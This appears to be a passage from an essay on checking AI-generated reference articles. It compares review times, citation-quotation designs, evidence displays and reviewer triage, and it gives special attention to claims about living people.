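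OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, compared the time needed to do and to review other kinds of professional work. Experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves, and graders spent an average of 109 minutes reviewing a model's version. If an expert reviews the model's attempt and does the task from scratch when the attempt isn't good enough, using the model saves time only if the expert can keep more than about 28% of its attempts. GPT-4o's work was good enough 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed the experts down. GPT-5 reached 39%, which would have made them 1.12 times as fast, or 1.39 times if they let the model try repeatedly.

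Newer models would probably save more. However, the graders were comparing documents for quality, and a reviewer tracing every fact to its source would need more than 109 minutes. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses recorded times for experts working with AI on such tasks, including time spent on review and correction. On some tasks, the expert with AI took longer than the expert without it.

### Review designs

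An agent can make each claim easier to check by attaching the source sentence that supports it. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, timed 31 people as they checked cited sentences from seven systems. Sentences built from direct quotations were the quickest to check. Paraphrases took over 40% longer, and some of the freer text took up to three times as long. The agent can store a quotation behind each citation for the reviewer to open, since an encyclopedia article can't itself consist of quotations.

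The gains from evidence displays vary between experiments. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people who saw evidence sentences one at a time, in order of relevance, judged 94% of claims correctly after reading an average of 2.5 sentences, compared with 74% after 3.9 sentences for people who got a preselected set. In *PageGuide* (2026), a browser extension that points to the evidence on a web page raised accuracy on search tasks from 53% to 62%, but cut the average time per check only from 73 to 67 seconds.

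A quotation can also mislead if the source qualifies it on another page. In Irons's experiment, people judged lists and summaries more accurately with the full article than with a model's explanation, and probably more accurately than with selected paragraphs. Reviewers should therefore open the source when a claim summarises a long passage or states a cause.

Material about living people warrants full checks, because an error there can do far more harm than a wrong number of arches on a viaduct. Ignoring the time for repairs, a check is worthwhile in Lijo's model if the chance of an error, multiplied by the time the error would take up later, is greater than the time the check takes. At an error rate of 1%, a 3.52-minute check is worthwhile if an error would take up more than 352 minutes, or nearly six hours. Complaints and corrections over a biography that falsely reports a criminal conviction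 would easily take that long, and the false report would also harm the person.

Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggested that AI check the less important citations while they check the critical ones themselves.

If people miss 30% of errors, one reader is not enough for the critical claims. Suppose 30 of the 150 claims concern living people, and two reviewers check each of them independently, while triage with the better checker covers the other 120. This would take about 4.8 hours, a little over half the time of one full check. It would leave about 4.7 bad claims, slightly more than the 4.5 left by the full check, but only 0.3 of them would concern living people, down from 0.9. None of the experiments has tested this arrangement, and two reviewers would probably miss some of the same errors.

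**Expert reading.** Experts' time is better spent on the whole article than on single citations. *DeepFact* found in a pilot that a specialist in one branch of language model research was slower and less reliable on a neighbouring branch. Attention also declined over long sessions. But experts can catch errors that a citation check would miss, as Al Kalbani's experts did with the definition of the Spanish plume. An expert could read the article without the sources and list doubtful statements, missing topics and overstated agreement. Someone else could then check the citations.

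Publishing first and relying on readers to report mistakes takes the least checking time before publication, but in Lijo's terms it moves that time to whoever finds the mistake. Readers can take years to find one, as with the skyscraper's floor count on Wikipedia, and many will not look, because citations make people more trusting. Somebody also has to act on the reports, as Grokipedia's backlog showed. A site that publishes articles before they are fully checked could at least mark the claims that a person has checked, so that readers know which ones they still need to check.
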